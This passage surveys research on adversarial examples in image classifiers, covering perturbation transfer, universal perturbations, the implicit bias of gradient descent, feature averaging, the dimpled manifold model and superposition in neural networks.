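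Nakkiran trained a ResNet-18 on 10,000 of these images until it fitted 99.9% of the training labels, including nearly all the wrong ones. A perturbation of 0.01 then changed its prediction on almost every test image. When training stopped after one pass through the images, the network was robust.

Nakkiran argues that the network first learns the correct boundary, then has to make its score change steeply to fit the wrong labels. A white image labelled "white" and a white image labelled "black" differ only in their pixel noise, and are typically about 4.5 apart in ℓ2 distance, whereas white and black images are about 111 apart. Without pixel noise, all the white images would be identical and no network could fit the contradictory labels.

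But fitting wrong labels doesn't have to make a network this fragile. A classifier could fit every training label by making exceptions only for images within 0.05 of a mislabelled one in ℓ∞ norm. Two white images almost always differ by about 0.19 or more in at least one pixel value, so hardly any test image would be close to an exception. The classifier would therefore still resist perturbations of 0.01. This means the network's vulnerability also depends on how training fits the wrong labels.

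Theoretical work leads to a similar conclusion. *How benign is benign overfitting?* (2020) proves that, for some kinds of data, even a small amount of label noise causes substantial adversarial error in any classifier that fits the training set perfectly. *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise* (Paleka and Sanyal, 2022) extends this result to almost any data distribution. With enough training images, a large share of new images lie within the perturbation budget of a mislabelled training image, and a classifier that fits the wrong label is vulnerable on those new images.

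However, Paleka and Sanyal estimate that the theorem requires over 10⁷⁸⁴ images for MNIST at ε = 0.2, although label noise has a clear effect in experiments with 50,000. They also prove that no general theorem can require far fewer images. For points spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere, some classifier can fit all the wrong labels and remain robust even when the number of training points grows exponentially with the dimension. They conclude that the strong effect in practice must come partly from the data and from the tendencies of the model and its training method.

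Nakkiran's use of random labelling errors may also overstate how much mislabelling harms robustness in real datasets. In Paleka and Sanyal's experiments, human labellers' mistakes reduced robustness less than random errors at the same rate.

Engstrom and colleagues accept both of Nakkiran's constructions, since they argue only that fixing bugs will not be enough while networks also rely on fragile features. They never meant to claim that adversarial examples can't be bugs or that they result purely from the dataset. They see the black and white squares as partial support for their view, because standard networks remain robust on these images when there is no label noise or overfitting, which suggests that the data matter.

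With that concession, neither side claims that all perturbations are features or that all are bugs. It is still an open question which kind ordinary attacks mostly find, and much of the evidence comes from transfer.

### Why perturbations transfer

Ilyas and colleagues attribute transfer to shared features. Separately trained networks learn many of the same fragile patterns because the patterns are in the data, so reversing one of them fools every network that uses that pattern similarly.

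To test this, they trained five architectures on the fixed-target set they had made with a ResNet-50 and measured each one's accuracy on ordinary test images. They also measured how often the ResNet-50's perturbations fooled networks of each architecture that were trained on the original images with standard training. The architectures that learned more from the fixed-target set were also fooled more often.

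To check whether some architectures are just easier to push into any wrong answer, Ilyas and colleagues took Nakkiran's suggestion and repeated the comparison, counting only cases in which the second network chose the attacker's target class. The pattern was the same. Engstrom and colleagues add that Nakkiran's private perturbations, which hardly transfer and from which networks learn almost nothing, fall on the same trend line.

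Five architectures are a small sample, and an architecture that resembles ResNet-50 might share its quirks as well as its useful features. Shared quirks could explain the transfer but not the accuracy on ordinary photographs, which requires patterns that predict the correct class.

Shared features explain some cases of transfer better than others. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) reports that transfer between systems that detect faked media depends heavily on the particular pair of networks. It is strongly associated with shared pretraining, where both networks start from the same earlier training. Such networks may have quirks in common as well as features. A low transfer rate may therefore reflect a poor match between the two networks rather than a robust target.

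Transfer can also fail between networks that are both accurate and both vulnerable. *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017) gives the example of two models that each receive a different half of the input, so a perturbation aimed at one has no effect on the other. The same paper describes a dataset on which two models given the same inputs were still vulnerable to different perturbations, and an attacker had to combine two perturbations to fool both.

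Transfer also depends on the training objective. Li and colleagues found that perturbations hardly transfer between networks trained with labels and networks trained in other ways, such as learning to match altered copies of the same image. Networks with the same objective may still share features, but the result is evidence against the stronger idea that those features are useful to any system that learns from the images.

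Transfer is not unique to non-robust features either. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) reports that perturbations made against a robust classifier fool standard classifiers more often than perturbations made against a standard one. The proposed reason is that different networks share more of their robust features than non-robust ones. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) also finds that perturbations made against adversarially trained networks transfer better. Perturbations from standard networks are more model-specific, although they transfer well between closely related networks such as DenseNet-121 and DenseNet-201.

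### Directions that many images share

If perturbations change features of the data, the same directions should work on many images. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, found universal perturbations that change a network's answer on most photographs. Their method builds up one perturbation v from a set of images:

1. Start with v = 0 and take the first image.
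2. If v does not yet change the network's answer, find the smallest extra push that moves the image across the decision boundary, and add it to v.
3. Shrink v back to the budget if it has grown too large, and go on to the next image. Repeat until v fools enough of them.

"Universal Adversarial Perturbations" used 10,000 ImageNet photographs to compute one perturbation for each of six networks, with an ℓ∞ budget of 10 on the 256-level brightness scale. On 50,000 other photographs, these perturbations changed the networks' answers in 77.8% to 93.7% of cases. A perturbation built for GoogLeNet from only 500 images, fewer than one per class, still changed more than 30% of its answers.

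The perturbations also transferred between networks. A perturbation made for any one of the six networks changed 39% to 74% of each other network's answers. One made for VGG-19 changed at least 53% of every other network's answers.

To find out why this works, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed the smallest perturbation for each of many images, which points straight across the nearest part of the decision boundary. A small number of directions accounted for much of the variation in these vectors. If the boundary had unrelated orientations near different images, the vectors would have spread over all the dimensions.

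They then took a random combination of the 100 most important directions, out of more than 150,000 dimensions. It changed a network's answer on 38% of new images, compared with 10% for random noise and 85% for the universal perturbation, all with the same ℓ2 length.

Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues report that the important directions of different networks are aligned, and they use this to explain why adversarial perturbations transfer between networks. *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* found that the vulnerable directions around an image form a space of about 25 dimensions, and that different models share a significant part of it. Ilyas and colleagues suggest that the shared directions correspond to non-robust features that the networks use in similar ways.

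A perturbation that works on many images is weaker evidence of useful features than one that works on many networks. A linear classifier has the same worst direction for every image, whether or not its weights help to classify new ones. A deep network could in principle have a direction that fools it on most photographs but is useless for classification, which would be both a universal perturbation and a bug. It is harder to see why separately trained networks would share a useless direction, unless the training method tends to produce it.

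Liu, Shao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Low Rank Adaptation for Adversarial Perturbation* that the loss depends on the image only through the class scores, so its gradient is a weighted sum of the gradients of those scores. With ten classes, the gradient at each step of an attack therefore lies in a space of at most ten dimensions, compared with 3,072 for a CIFAR-10 image.

This doesn't explain universal perturbations, because the ten gradients can differ between images and change during an attack. An ℓ∞ attack also uses the sign of the gradient, which generally lies outside the ten-dimensional space. Liu and colleagues measured how perturbations alter the pattern of pixels within each image and found that most of the change falls on a few components, but this doesn't show whether different images share the same directions.

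Their attack experiments are more relevant to transfer. They considered an attacker who can query a network but can't see its weights. Such an attacker normally tries random directions, which takes many queries. Liu and colleagues instead used a different network and different images to find a small set of promising directions, and searched only those. The attacks then needed fewer queries and succeeded more often, which suggests that networks with different architectures and training data share some vulnerable directions.

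### How often ordinary attacks find private weaknesses

Nakkiran showed that private perturbations exist, but not how often a standard attack produces them. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* estimates this by checking how other copies of a network react to each perturbation. Crawford and colleagues trained four more copies of the attacked network from different random starting weights and averaged their class probabilities. They then measured how much each perturbation changed the average:

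JSΔ = (distance between the copies' average outputs before and after the attack) / (typical distance between their outputs for real images of the two classes)

The two classes are the image's original class and the one the attack produced. The distance is the Jensen–Shannon distance, which measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. A value near 1 means the attack changed the copies' outputs about as much as replacing the image with a real one from the other class would. A value near 0 means the copies' outputs hardly changed, so the perturbation exploited something specific to the attacked network.

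The researchers attacked ResNet-50 networks on CIFAR-10 with 100 steps of targeted PGD and kept only the perturbations that changed the network's prediction. The table gives the share of these perturbations with a JSΔ below 0.10. It includes results for standard training, adversarial training and sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which trains a network to keep its loss low even when its weights shift slightly.

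| ℓ∞ budget | Standard training | SAM | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% | 27.8% | not reported |
| 3/255 | 39.6% | 16.2% | not reported |
| 5/255 | 14.5% | 3.8% | 42.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 36.6% |
| 16/255 | not reported | not reported | 24.5% |
| 32/255 | not reported | not reported | 3.5% |

Under a very small budget, most successful attacks on the standard network worked only on that network, but at the usual budget of 8/255, almost none were so limited. The same trend appeared on SVHN, where the share of successful attacks that worked only on a standard network fell from 34.7% at 3/255 to 1.2% at 16/255.

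These results fit well with Nakkiran's. At 8/255, an attacker who looks for private perturbations finds one for nearly every image, but ordinary PGD almost always produces a perturbation that also affects other copies. Crawford and colleagues suggest that predictive features dominate the gradient because they shape the loss throughout training. Small budgets are often enough to exploit a private weakness but too small to change a feature much.

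The measure probably overstates the role of features. All five networks had the same architecture, data and training method, so a useless direction that this training method regularly produces would count as a feature of the data. A perturbation with a high JSΔ has a substantial shared part, but may also have a private one. Crawford and colleagues say that the two kinds probably lie on a continuous spectrum, and that their method may fail where repeated training runs produce very different networks.

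A separate test supports the distinction. The researchers applied the random flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes from the network's training to images perturbed with a budget of 16/255. After these changes, 95.1% of ordinary perturbed images kept the target label. Of the images with private perturbations, made by Nakkiran's method, only 3.9% kept it and 85.7% returned to their original class. The private perturbations depended on precise pixel values, and the loss around them formed a sharp, narrow dip.

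SAM appears to remove many of these private weaknesses without making the features themselves more robust. It raised robust accuracy from 66.5% to 79.1% against perturbations of up to 1/255. But the smallest ℓ2 perturbation that substantially changed the features averaged 0.38 for both the standard network and the SAM network, compared with 1.61 for the adversarially trained network.

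## How gradient descent produces vulnerable directions

Separately trained networks may share a weakness because they learned the same features, or because the same training method gave each the same flaw. Theorists have studied the second possibility in problems simple enough for exact proofs. In these problems, there is a robust network that fits the training data perfectly, but gradient descent still ends at a fragile one. Many settings of the weights classify the training data correctly, and gradient descent's tendency to reach some rather than others is called its implicit bias.

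Most of the proofs concern networks with two classes and one hidden layer. Each hidden neuron computes a weighted sum of the input values, subtracts a threshold, and outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise (the ReLU rule). The network's score is a weighted sum of these outputs, and the sign of the score gives the class.

### Two networks for the same hundred clusters

Suppose each input consists of 10,000 numbers, and the inputs form 100 tight clusters, 50 in each class. The cluster centres are at right angles to one another, and each has length 100. If we choose axes so that one points along each centre, only those 100 coordinates matter. The centre of the seventh cluster then has 100 in its seventh coordinate and 0 in the others. Any two centres are about 141 apart, so no classifier can withstand perturbations much longer than half that distance, about 71, at every centre.

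One network that solves this problem has two neurons. The first adds up the 50 coordinates of the positive class, and the second adds up the 50 of the negative class, so each neuron's weights are proportional to the sum of its class's centres. The score is the first output minus the second, which is 100 − 0 at any positive centre.

An attacker can lower every positive coordinate by 1 and raise every negative coordinate by 1. The first neuron's sum falls from 100 to 50 and the second's rises from 0 to 50, so the score is zero, and a slightly larger perturbation gives the wrong class. This perturbation changes 100 coordinates by 1 each, so its length is √100 = 10. It points along the difference between the two sums of centres, at an angle of 82 degrees to the line from the input to any centre of the other class.

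Another network has 100 neurons, each of which reads one coordinate and has a threshold of 50. At a centre, one neuron outputs 50 and the rest output zero. A perturbation shorter than 50 can't lower the active neuron's coordinate to 50 or raise any other coordinate to 50. The active neuron therefore stays on, the others stay off, and the classification doesn't change.

Without the thresholds, every other neuron would be on the verge of responding, and a perturbation of length 14, spread over the 50 opposing coordinates and the input's own, would cancel the score.

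### Why training ends at the fragile network

Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, start from an earlier theorem about gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Under losses such as cross-entropy, the weights keep growing after the network has classified every training input correctly, but their proportions settle down. They approach a stationary point of this problem:

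minimise ½‖θ‖² subject to yᵢ·f(xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every training input xᵢ

Here θ contains all the weights and thresholds, and f is the score. A stationary point meets the necessary conditions for a minimum, but it need not be the minimum.

The example with a hundred clusters shows why small weights and robustness can conflict. Each network in the table is scaled so that its score is 1 or −1 at every cluster centre. Doubling a neuron's incoming weights and threshold while halving its outgoing weight doesn't change the score, so the last column gives the smallest total that this kind of rescaling allows.

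| Network | Shortest perturbation that cancels the score | ½‖θ‖² |
|---|---|---|
| Two summing neurons | 10 | 0.14 |
| One neuron per cluster, no threshold | 14 | 1 |
| One neuron per cluster, threshold of 50 | 50 | 100 |

The robust network has by far the largest total, mostly because the total includes its thresholds. In a linear classifier, smaller weights for the same scores mean a greater distance to the boundary, but this relationship no longer holds in a network with a hidden layer.

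Vardi and colleagues prove that when the training inputs are nearly orthogonal, the network at every stationary point is vulnerable to small perturbations. They consider m inputs of length √d in d dimensions, with a fixed share in each class. A network exists that withstands perturbations up to a constant fraction of √d. But at any stationary point, adding or subtracting a single vector proportional to Σ yᵢxᵢ, with length of order √(d/m), flips the predicted class of every training input. With one training input at each of the hundred centres, √(d/m) is 10.

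The vector depends only on the training data, so it fools every network of this type that reaches a stationary point on that data, whatever the number of neurons or the starting weights. Perturbations can therefore transfer between networks because a shared training method led them all to the same poor way of classifying the inputs, even when better ways exist.

The theorem covers only small training sets. For images the size of CIFAR-10's, it would allow at most 1,024 training images, even if they were all exactly orthogonal. Vardi and colleagues found the same weakness well beyond this limit in experiments on up to d^1.5 random points with random labels. At least 92% of the points had scores within 10% of the smallest margin, and one vector much shorter than √d flipped the classification of all those points. Increasing the number of neurons from 100 to 8,000 barely changed the length required.

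*The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) extends the result to new inputs and much larger training sets by replacing the single points with k clusters. If the training loss gets low enough, the network approaches one that classifies nearly all new inputs correctly, however many neurons it has. But a perturbation of length on the order of √(d/k), along the difference between the sums of each class's cluster centres, fools that network on nearly all new inputs. A network with one thresholded neuron per cluster would withstand perturbations of length √d/8. The same implicit bias therefore prevents harmful overfitting and makes the network fragile. When the clusters are tight, even a classifier that copies the label of the nearest training input is more robust than the trained network.

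At realistic sizes, the proof applies only to extremely tight clusters. With 100 orthogonal centres in 10,000 dimensions, inputs must lie within about 0.24 of their centre, while the centres are 141 apart.

### Feature averaging

*Feature Averaging* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) analyses what individual neurons learn, which the theorems about stationary points don't cover. It follows the weights through a finite number of gradient steps, starting from very small random values. It proves that the weights of every neuron that contributes to the positive class approach a multiple of the sum of the positive centres, and likewise for the negative class. Gradient descent thus finds many copies of the two summing neurons. The resulting network is almost perfectly accurate on clean inputs and almost always wrong under perturbations of order √(d/k).

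Training has built a non-robust feature out of robust ones, as Ilyas and colleagues define those terms. In the hundred-cluster example, the difference between the two sums has a usefulness of 1 but a robust usefulness of −1 under an ℓ2 budget of 20. A single thresholded neuron has a usefulness of 0.10, because it responds to one cluster in a hundred, but its robust usefulness is still 0.06.

Min and Vidal had conjectured this outcome in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?* (2024) and gave an intuitive reason for it. When the weights are tiny, a neuron at first changes its direction much more than its size. A ReLU neuron turns towards the sum of the training inputs of its class that activate it, with each input counting equally. For example, if its direction has components of 0.8 and 0.6 along two centres, both centres pull on it equally, so it turns towards the direction halfway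 between them.

Min and Vidal change this with an activation function that raises the neuron's positive output to a power p and divides it by ‖w‖^(p−1), where w is the neuron's weight vector. Each input then pulls in proportion to the cosine of its angle with the neuron, raised to the power p − 1. With p = 3, the two pulls in the example are in the ratio 0.64 to 0.36, or 1.78 to 1. This exceeds the 1.33 to 1 ratio of the neuron's own components, so the neuron turns further towards the first centre. These neurons tend to end up representing one cluster each.

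A classifier built from such neurons withstands perturbations up to about 0.71 times the length of a centre, or 71 in the example, which is close to the best possible. Min and Vidal prove only how neurons turn early in training, and only for a training set made up of the centres themselves. They conjecture the rest and support it with simulations of ten clusters in 1,000 dimensions.

They also trained networks to classify MNIST digits as even or odd, which puts five digits in each class. Networks with larger p were more robust and slightly more accurate on clean images. But their neurons didn't learn individual digits, so the theory may not explain the improvement. Min and Vidal suggest that the networks improved because the hidden layer's outputs varied along more directions when p was larger.

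### Finer labels

Li and colleagues keep the ReLU neurons and change the labels instead. They train a network to predict each input's cluster, then add up the probabilities of the clusters in each class to get a two-class prediction. They prove that each neuron's weights then line up with one cluster centre, and that the two-class prediction withstands perturbations of order √d.

Finer labels don't guarantee robustness by themselves. Li and colleagues construct another network that names every cluster correctly, but in which each neuron adds the sum of all the centres in the class to its own centre. In the hundred-cluster example, a perturbation of length 20 would fool this network. Gradient descent doesn't end at it, so the implicit bias helps to prevent fragility when there are a hundred labels, even though the same bias causes fragility when there are two.

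The proofs require the number of input dimensions to be at least of order k¹⁰, where k is the number of clusters. For ten clusters, that is ten billion dimensions, ignoring constant factors. But in simulations with ten clusters, averaging appeared in only 3,072 dimensions with 1,000 training inputs.

Li and colleagues merged the first five CIFAR-10 classes into one class and the last five into another. They took a ResNet-18 already trained on the ten original classes, replaced its final layer with a small two-layer network, and trained only that network. When it was trained with two labels, each neuron's weights lined up about equally with the typical activations of all five original classes in one of the merged classes, whereas with ten labels they lined up mainly with one class.

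They also trained ResNet-18 networks from scratch on the merged CIFAR-10 classes and on odd and even MNIST digits. On the two-class tasks, networks trained with all ten labels were more accurate under ℓ2 PGD attacks than networks trained with two.

Ten labels aren't enough to make a classifier robust, since ordinary CIFAR-10 classifiers already use ten and have almost no robust accuracy at the usual perturbation budgets. This is possibly because each class contains many clusters, such as different breeds and poses of dog. There is no agreed way to count the clusters in a set of photographs, so this explanation is hard to test. Li and colleagues expect averaging to take more complicated forms in real networks, such as combining several robust local features into a single fragile one.

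### Dense mixtures in the weights

*Feature Purification* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2020) studies inputs that combine several patterns, unlike the hundred-cluster problem, where each input belongs to one cluster. The d patterns, M₁ to M_d, are orthogonal. Each input contains positive or negative amounts of only about k of them, plus noise. The label is the sign of Σ wⱼ* zⱼ, where zⱼ is the amount of pattern j in the input and the fixed numbers wⱼ* are similar in size.

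Allen-Zhu and Li prove that standard training gives many neurons weights of roughly the form

Mⱼ + (k/d)·Σ w*ᵢMᵢ, summed over all the other patterns i

The first part is a pure feature. They call the second part a dense mixture, because it contains a little of every other pattern.

For example, let d = 10,000 and k = 25, and let every w* be 1 or −1. An input of length 1 then contains 25 patterns in amounts of about 0.2. If the neuron's own pattern is among them, it contributes 0.2 to the neuron's sum, while the mixture contributes at most 25 × 0.2 × 0.0025 = 0.0125. A perturbation of length 0.2 can change all 10,000 patterns by 0.002 each, with signs that match the mixture. The mixture then contributes 10,000 × 0.002 × 0.0025 = 0.05, at least four times its contribution for any ordinary input of this kind. The mixtures in different neurons point in nearly the same direction, so the same perturbation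 affects all the neurons.

In every input, y·Σ wⱼ*zⱼ is positive or zero, so the direction Σ wⱼ*Mⱼ correlates with the label, and gradient steps keep adding a little of this mixture to each neuron. The mixture hardly affects the scores of ordinary inputs, so removing it would barely reduce the standard training loss.

Allen-Zhu and Li prove that the resulting fragility remains with unlimited training data and with weight decay, which shrinks the weights during training, so overfitting doesn't cause it. Superposition doesn't either, because there are no more patterns than dimensions.

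Adversarial training adds perturbations along the mixtures to the training inputs, so that the mixtures increase the training loss. Allen-Zhu and Li prove that this training removes the mixtures with only a small change in the total weights, and that the network then withstands every perturbation up to a length close to 1/√k. They call the removal feature purification.

The guarantee improves on the length at which standard training fails by only a small power of k. In the proof, the neurons' thresholds also rise on a fixed schedule instead of being learned by gradient descent.

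Allen-Zhu and Li took standard CIFAR-10 networks and continued training them on adversarial images. For a ResNet-34, robust accuracy rose from 0% to over 42%, while clean accuracy fell from over 80% to somewhat over 65%. Most neurons' new weights had a cosine of roughly 0.8 or more with their weights before adversarial training, but 0.2 or less with their random starting values. Adversarial training therefore seems to have modified existing features instead of replacing them. But at a cosine of 0.8, the part of the new weights perpendicular to the old ones is 60% as long as the full new weight vector, which is a much larger change than the theorem describes.

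### Directions that training never constrains

Averaged features and dense mixtures are both combinations of patterns in the training data. According to a rival account, perturbations mostly move images off the surface they lie on, in directions unrelated to the classes.

Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, prove that gradient descent produces vulnerable directions when the training inputs lie in a linear subspace. Each gradient step adds a weighted sum of training inputs to a neuron's weights, so the weights keep their random starting values in directions perpendicular to the subspace. These values have no effect on real inputs, but an attacker can change the network's output by perturbing an input in those directions.

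Suppose ℓ of the d input dimensions are perpendicular to the data, and an input activates k of the network's m hidden neurons. With high probability, the part of the score's gradient perpendicular to the data has a length of at least √(kℓ/(2md)). Melamed and colleagues report that 216 directions contain 95% of the variance in CIFAR-10. If the images lay entirely in those directions and each activated half the neurons, the bound would be 0.48.

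A large gradient doesn't guarantee a short adversarial perturbation, because the gradient could change as the input moves. A second theorem constructs a short perturbation from the leftover weights, and only its sign and length can differ between inputs. But this theorem requires many more unused dimensions than neurons, so for images the size of CIFAR-10's, it covers networks with at most eight hidden neurons.

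*The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* extends the idea to curved surfaces and deep networks, though without a proof. In its account, training has two phases. First, the decision boundary quickly moves close to the image surface, because most corrections to misclassified images push it in that direction. Then training slowly makes shallow dimples in the boundary so that it passes on the correct side of each group of images. Because the score changes steeply perpendicular to the surface, shallow dimples are enough to put the images on the correct side, but a tiny step in that direction also crosses the boundary.

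In small experiments with data on a line or a plane, the boundary moved close to the data in the first few epochs and formed dimples later. According to this model, adversarial training deepens the dimples. When they are deep enough, the shortest path across the boundary runs partly along the image surface, which would explain why adversarial perturbations for robust networks look somewhat like the target class.

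The model also explains why other perturbations look like noise. A random unit-length direction perpendicular to the surface is spread over all the pixel values, with a typical component of 1/√3,072 ≈ 0.018 for CIFAR-10. But a sum of many patterns can also look like noise, so we can't use a perturbation's appearance to distinguish between the two accounts.

### Can off-surface perturbations teach useful features?

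The relabelled datasets provide a better test, because networks trained on them learned to classify ordinary photographs. Leftover random weights can't explain this. Real images have no component along the directions where those weights matter, so a network that copied the weights would learn nothing about real images. The leftover weights also differ between networks, so perturbations based on them shouldn't transfer. They better explain perturbations specific to one network, such as Nakkiran's.

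Melamed and colleagues also show that smaller starting weights or a strong enough penalty on large weights (weight decay) can make their networks much more robust to perpendicular perturbations. But Johnson and Rim (2026) point out in *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* that weight decay generally doesn't make networks robust in practice. So weights left over from initialization are unlikely to be the main cause of vulnerability in ordinary networks.

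The dimpled manifold model does better with fixed targets, because the dimples contain information about the classes and a student might reproduce them.

Random target labels are harder to explain with the dimpled manifold model. In its example with two classes, cats and guacamole, half the images of each class get the label "cat". The attack pushes those images above the surface and the rest below it. If it pushes them all equally far, a boundary along the surface itself fits every label, whatever the shape of the dimples. A classifier with that boundary would do no better than guessing on unperturbed images, but the classifiers that Ilyas and colleagues trained on such images did much better. Pushes of unequal length could explain this if they preserve some trace of the dimples. Otherwise, the perturbations must also have components along the surface, in directions where real images of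 different classes differ.

Feature averaging explains the students' success more easily. In the hundred-cluster example, the perturbation points along the difference between the two sums of centres, and a student that learned this direction would classify every centre correctly. Allen-Zhu and Li similarly conjecture that the relabelled datasets work because the perturbations add dense mixtures to the training images.

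These theories are also incomplete because they predict one perturbation direction for all inputs. In experiments, student networks learned more from perturbations computed for each image than from universal ones, so real networks must combine features in ways that depend on the image.

### How few directions matter

Johnson and Rim propose a way to calculate a small set of sensitive directions for each image from a network's weights and activations. For a given input, let z be the list of values entering a ReLU layer. The layer replaces the negative values with zeros, which has the same effect as multiplying z by the matrix I − vvᵀ, where v is the unit vector along z − |z|. Rewriting every ReLU layer this way splits the network into a part that is the same for all inputs and a correction that depends on the input. The correction responds to at most one input direction per ReLU layer. Johnson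 and Rim find these directions by passing the change that each ReLU layer makes to z back through the weights of the earlier layers.

Johnson and Rim tested this on a convolutional network with 99.48% accuracy on MNIST. After they rewrote its pooling steps as ReLU layers, the method gave seven directions out of 784 for each image. AutoAttack, with an ℓ2 budget of 10% of each image's length, fooled the network on 28.01% of test images. When they removed the part of each perturbation that lay in the seven directions, the success rate fell to 9.20%. When they removed the part in seven random directions instead, it fell to 25.42%.

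Some of this drop may occur because removing a large component shortens a perturbation and so weakens the attack, and the comparison didn't hold length constant. The seven directions also weren't enough for a strong attack. Moving images along one direction at a time, by up to three times the original size limit, fooled the network on 7.79% of them, compared with 1.88% for random directions.

Johnson and Rim then trained a network with a penalty on the score changes associated with these directions. For ℓ2 perturbations of up to 2% of an image's ℓ2 norm, it was about as robust as a network adversarially trained with three PGD steps. At 15%, its robust accuracy was 60.33%, compared with 17.54% after standard training and 76.03% after adversarial training with 40 steps. The method describes the network only near the original image, which may be why it works less well for larger perturbations.

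These results support the idea that small perturbations depend heavily on a few directions, at least on MNIST. But they don't favour either account of where the directions come from. The calculation uses no labels, and Johnson and Rim didn't measure whether the seven directions lie along the image surface or help to predict the class. The perturbations they found with PGD looked more like smudged pencil than static, so the noisy appearance that the dimpled manifold model is meant to explain depends partly on the type of attack.

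## Interference between features that share dimensions

The dense mixtures that Allen-Zhu and Li studied arise in networks with a dimension for every pattern. Many networks have too few dimensions for that. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of ResNet-18, which computes the scores of ImageNet's 1,000 classes from 512 numbers, so the directions it uses for the classes can't all be at right angles to each other. A network that represents more features than it has dimensions stores them in superposition, and several researchers have proposed that attackers exploit the resulting overlap.

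In this research, a layer stores a feature as a direction in its activations. If feature i has the value xᵢ and the direction wᵢ, of length 1, the activations are h = Σ xᵢwᵢ. Later layers can read the feature back with the inner product

wᵢ·h = xᵢ + Σ xⱼ(wᵢ·wⱼ), summed over all the other features j

The sum is the interference from the other features. It is zero if the features' directions are at right angles, and small for most inputs if the features are sparse, meaning that each is zero most of the time. For example, a detector of floppy ears is zero for most photographs because they contain no floppy ears.

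### Five features in a plane

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained small networks to compress a list of features x into fewer numbers and then rebuild it:

h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

The columns of W are the directions wᵢ, and b contains a constant for each feature. When all five features were always active, the network stored only the two most important ones in its two dimensions, at right angles to each other. When each feature was zero 90% of the time, the network stored all five, with their directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

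In a regular pentagon, neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart and have an inner product of 0.31. Non-neighbouring directions are 144 degrees apart and have an inner product of −0.81. Suppose only the first feature is active, with a value of 1. Its two neighbours then have readouts of 0.31, and the other two features have readouts of −0.81. Adding a constant of −0.31 cancels the neighbours' false positives, and the ReLU sets the negative readouts to zero. The constant also lowers the first feature's readout from 1 to 0.69. A linear network can't filter out interference this way, and Elhage and colleagues found no superposition in linear networks.

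Suppose an attacker can change each of the five inputs by up to 0.2 to raise the first feature's readout as much as possible.

| Feature | Overlap with the first | Change to the input | Effect on the first readout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | +0.2 | +0.20 |
| 2 | 0.31 | +0.2 | +0.06 |
| 3 | −0.81 | −0.2 | +0.16 |
| 4 | −0.81 | −0.2 | +0.16 |
| 5 | 0.31 | +0.2 | +0.06 |

The total is 0.2 × 3.24, or about 0.65. If the five directions were at right angles, the attacker could change the readout by only 0.2. Each effect is smaller than the 0.31 that the constant removes, but their total exceeds it.

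The gap widens as more features share each dimension. With an ℓ2 budget of ε, an attacker can change one readout by ε when there is no overlap, and by ε√(n/m) when n directions are spread evenly over m dimensions. For the pentagon, the change is 1.58ε.

Suppose a layer with 512 dimensions stores 5,000 features in random directions. The inner product of two directions is typically about 0.04. If 20 features are active, each with a value of 1, the interference on the readout of any other feature is usually around 0.2, because the positive and negative contributions partly cancel. An attacker who moves all 5,000 features by just 0.01, with signs chosen so that the effects add up, changes that readout by about 1.8. This is the linearity argument applied to features instead of pixels.

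### How the angles set the perturbation direction

To see which way an attack points, treat the five pentagon features as evidence for five classes, and let the network choose the class with the highest readout. Stevinson and colleagues show that in a linear network of this kind, the ℓ2 perturbation that most favours class k over class j is proportional to

Wᵀ(wₖ − wⱼ)

Each input changes in proportion to the overlap between its direction and the difference between the two class directions. For an attack from class 1 to class 2, the entries for the five inputs are −0.69, 0.69, 1.12, 0 and −1.12. The largest changes are to the evidence for classes 3 and 5, which are neither the original class nor the target. If the directions were at right angles to each other, only the first two entries would be nonzero.

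An input of (1, 0, 0, 0, 0) clearly belongs to class 1. An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.2 can turn it into (0.8, 0.2, 0.2, 0, −0.2). Class 1 still has four times as much evidence as any other class, but the readouts are now 0.64 for class 1 and 0.67 for class 2, so the network chooses class 2. Without overlap, the attacker would need a budget of 0.5 to make the evidence for the two classes equal.

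In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) use the same reasoning to explain why perturbations look like noise. The features an attack changes may have nothing in common except that they overlap with the target in the network's activations. In an image, the attack would add a little of some unrelated patterns and subtract a little of others, and the choice of which to add and which to subtract would make no sense to a person.

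This explanation is plausible, but toy models can't test it because their inputs are the features themselves rather than pixels. Perturbations would also look like noise if they came from dense mixtures or from directions perpendicular to the image manifold.

### Changing superposition in toy models

Elhage and colleagues varied the amount of superposition in their networks by changing the sparsity of the features. They then attacked each network with ℓ2 perturbations of up to 10% of the average input length. Gradient descent attacks worked poorly on very sparse inputs because the ReLU outputs were zero 99% of the time, leaving no gradient to follow. The researchers instead calculated the best attack on each feature from WᵀW and used the most harmful one.

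Vulnerability rose more than threefold as superposition formed, and it closely followed the number of features per dimension. Superposition is the best solution for sparse features even with unlimited data, so overfitting doesn't explain the rise. But these networks reconstruct features rather than classify images, so "vulnerability" here means how much a perturbation increases the reconstruction error. Elhage and colleagues were reluctant to say how far superposition accounts for adversarial examples in practice, because other convincing theories don't involve it.

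In their first experiment, Gorton and Lewis trained 30 networks at different sparsity levels, each with 100 features and 20 dimensions. They used a one-step gradient attack that started from a slightly noisy input to avoid missing gradients. Vulnerability again rose with superposition, except for a dip where the networks stored features in pairs pointing in opposite directions. They have no explanation for the dip.

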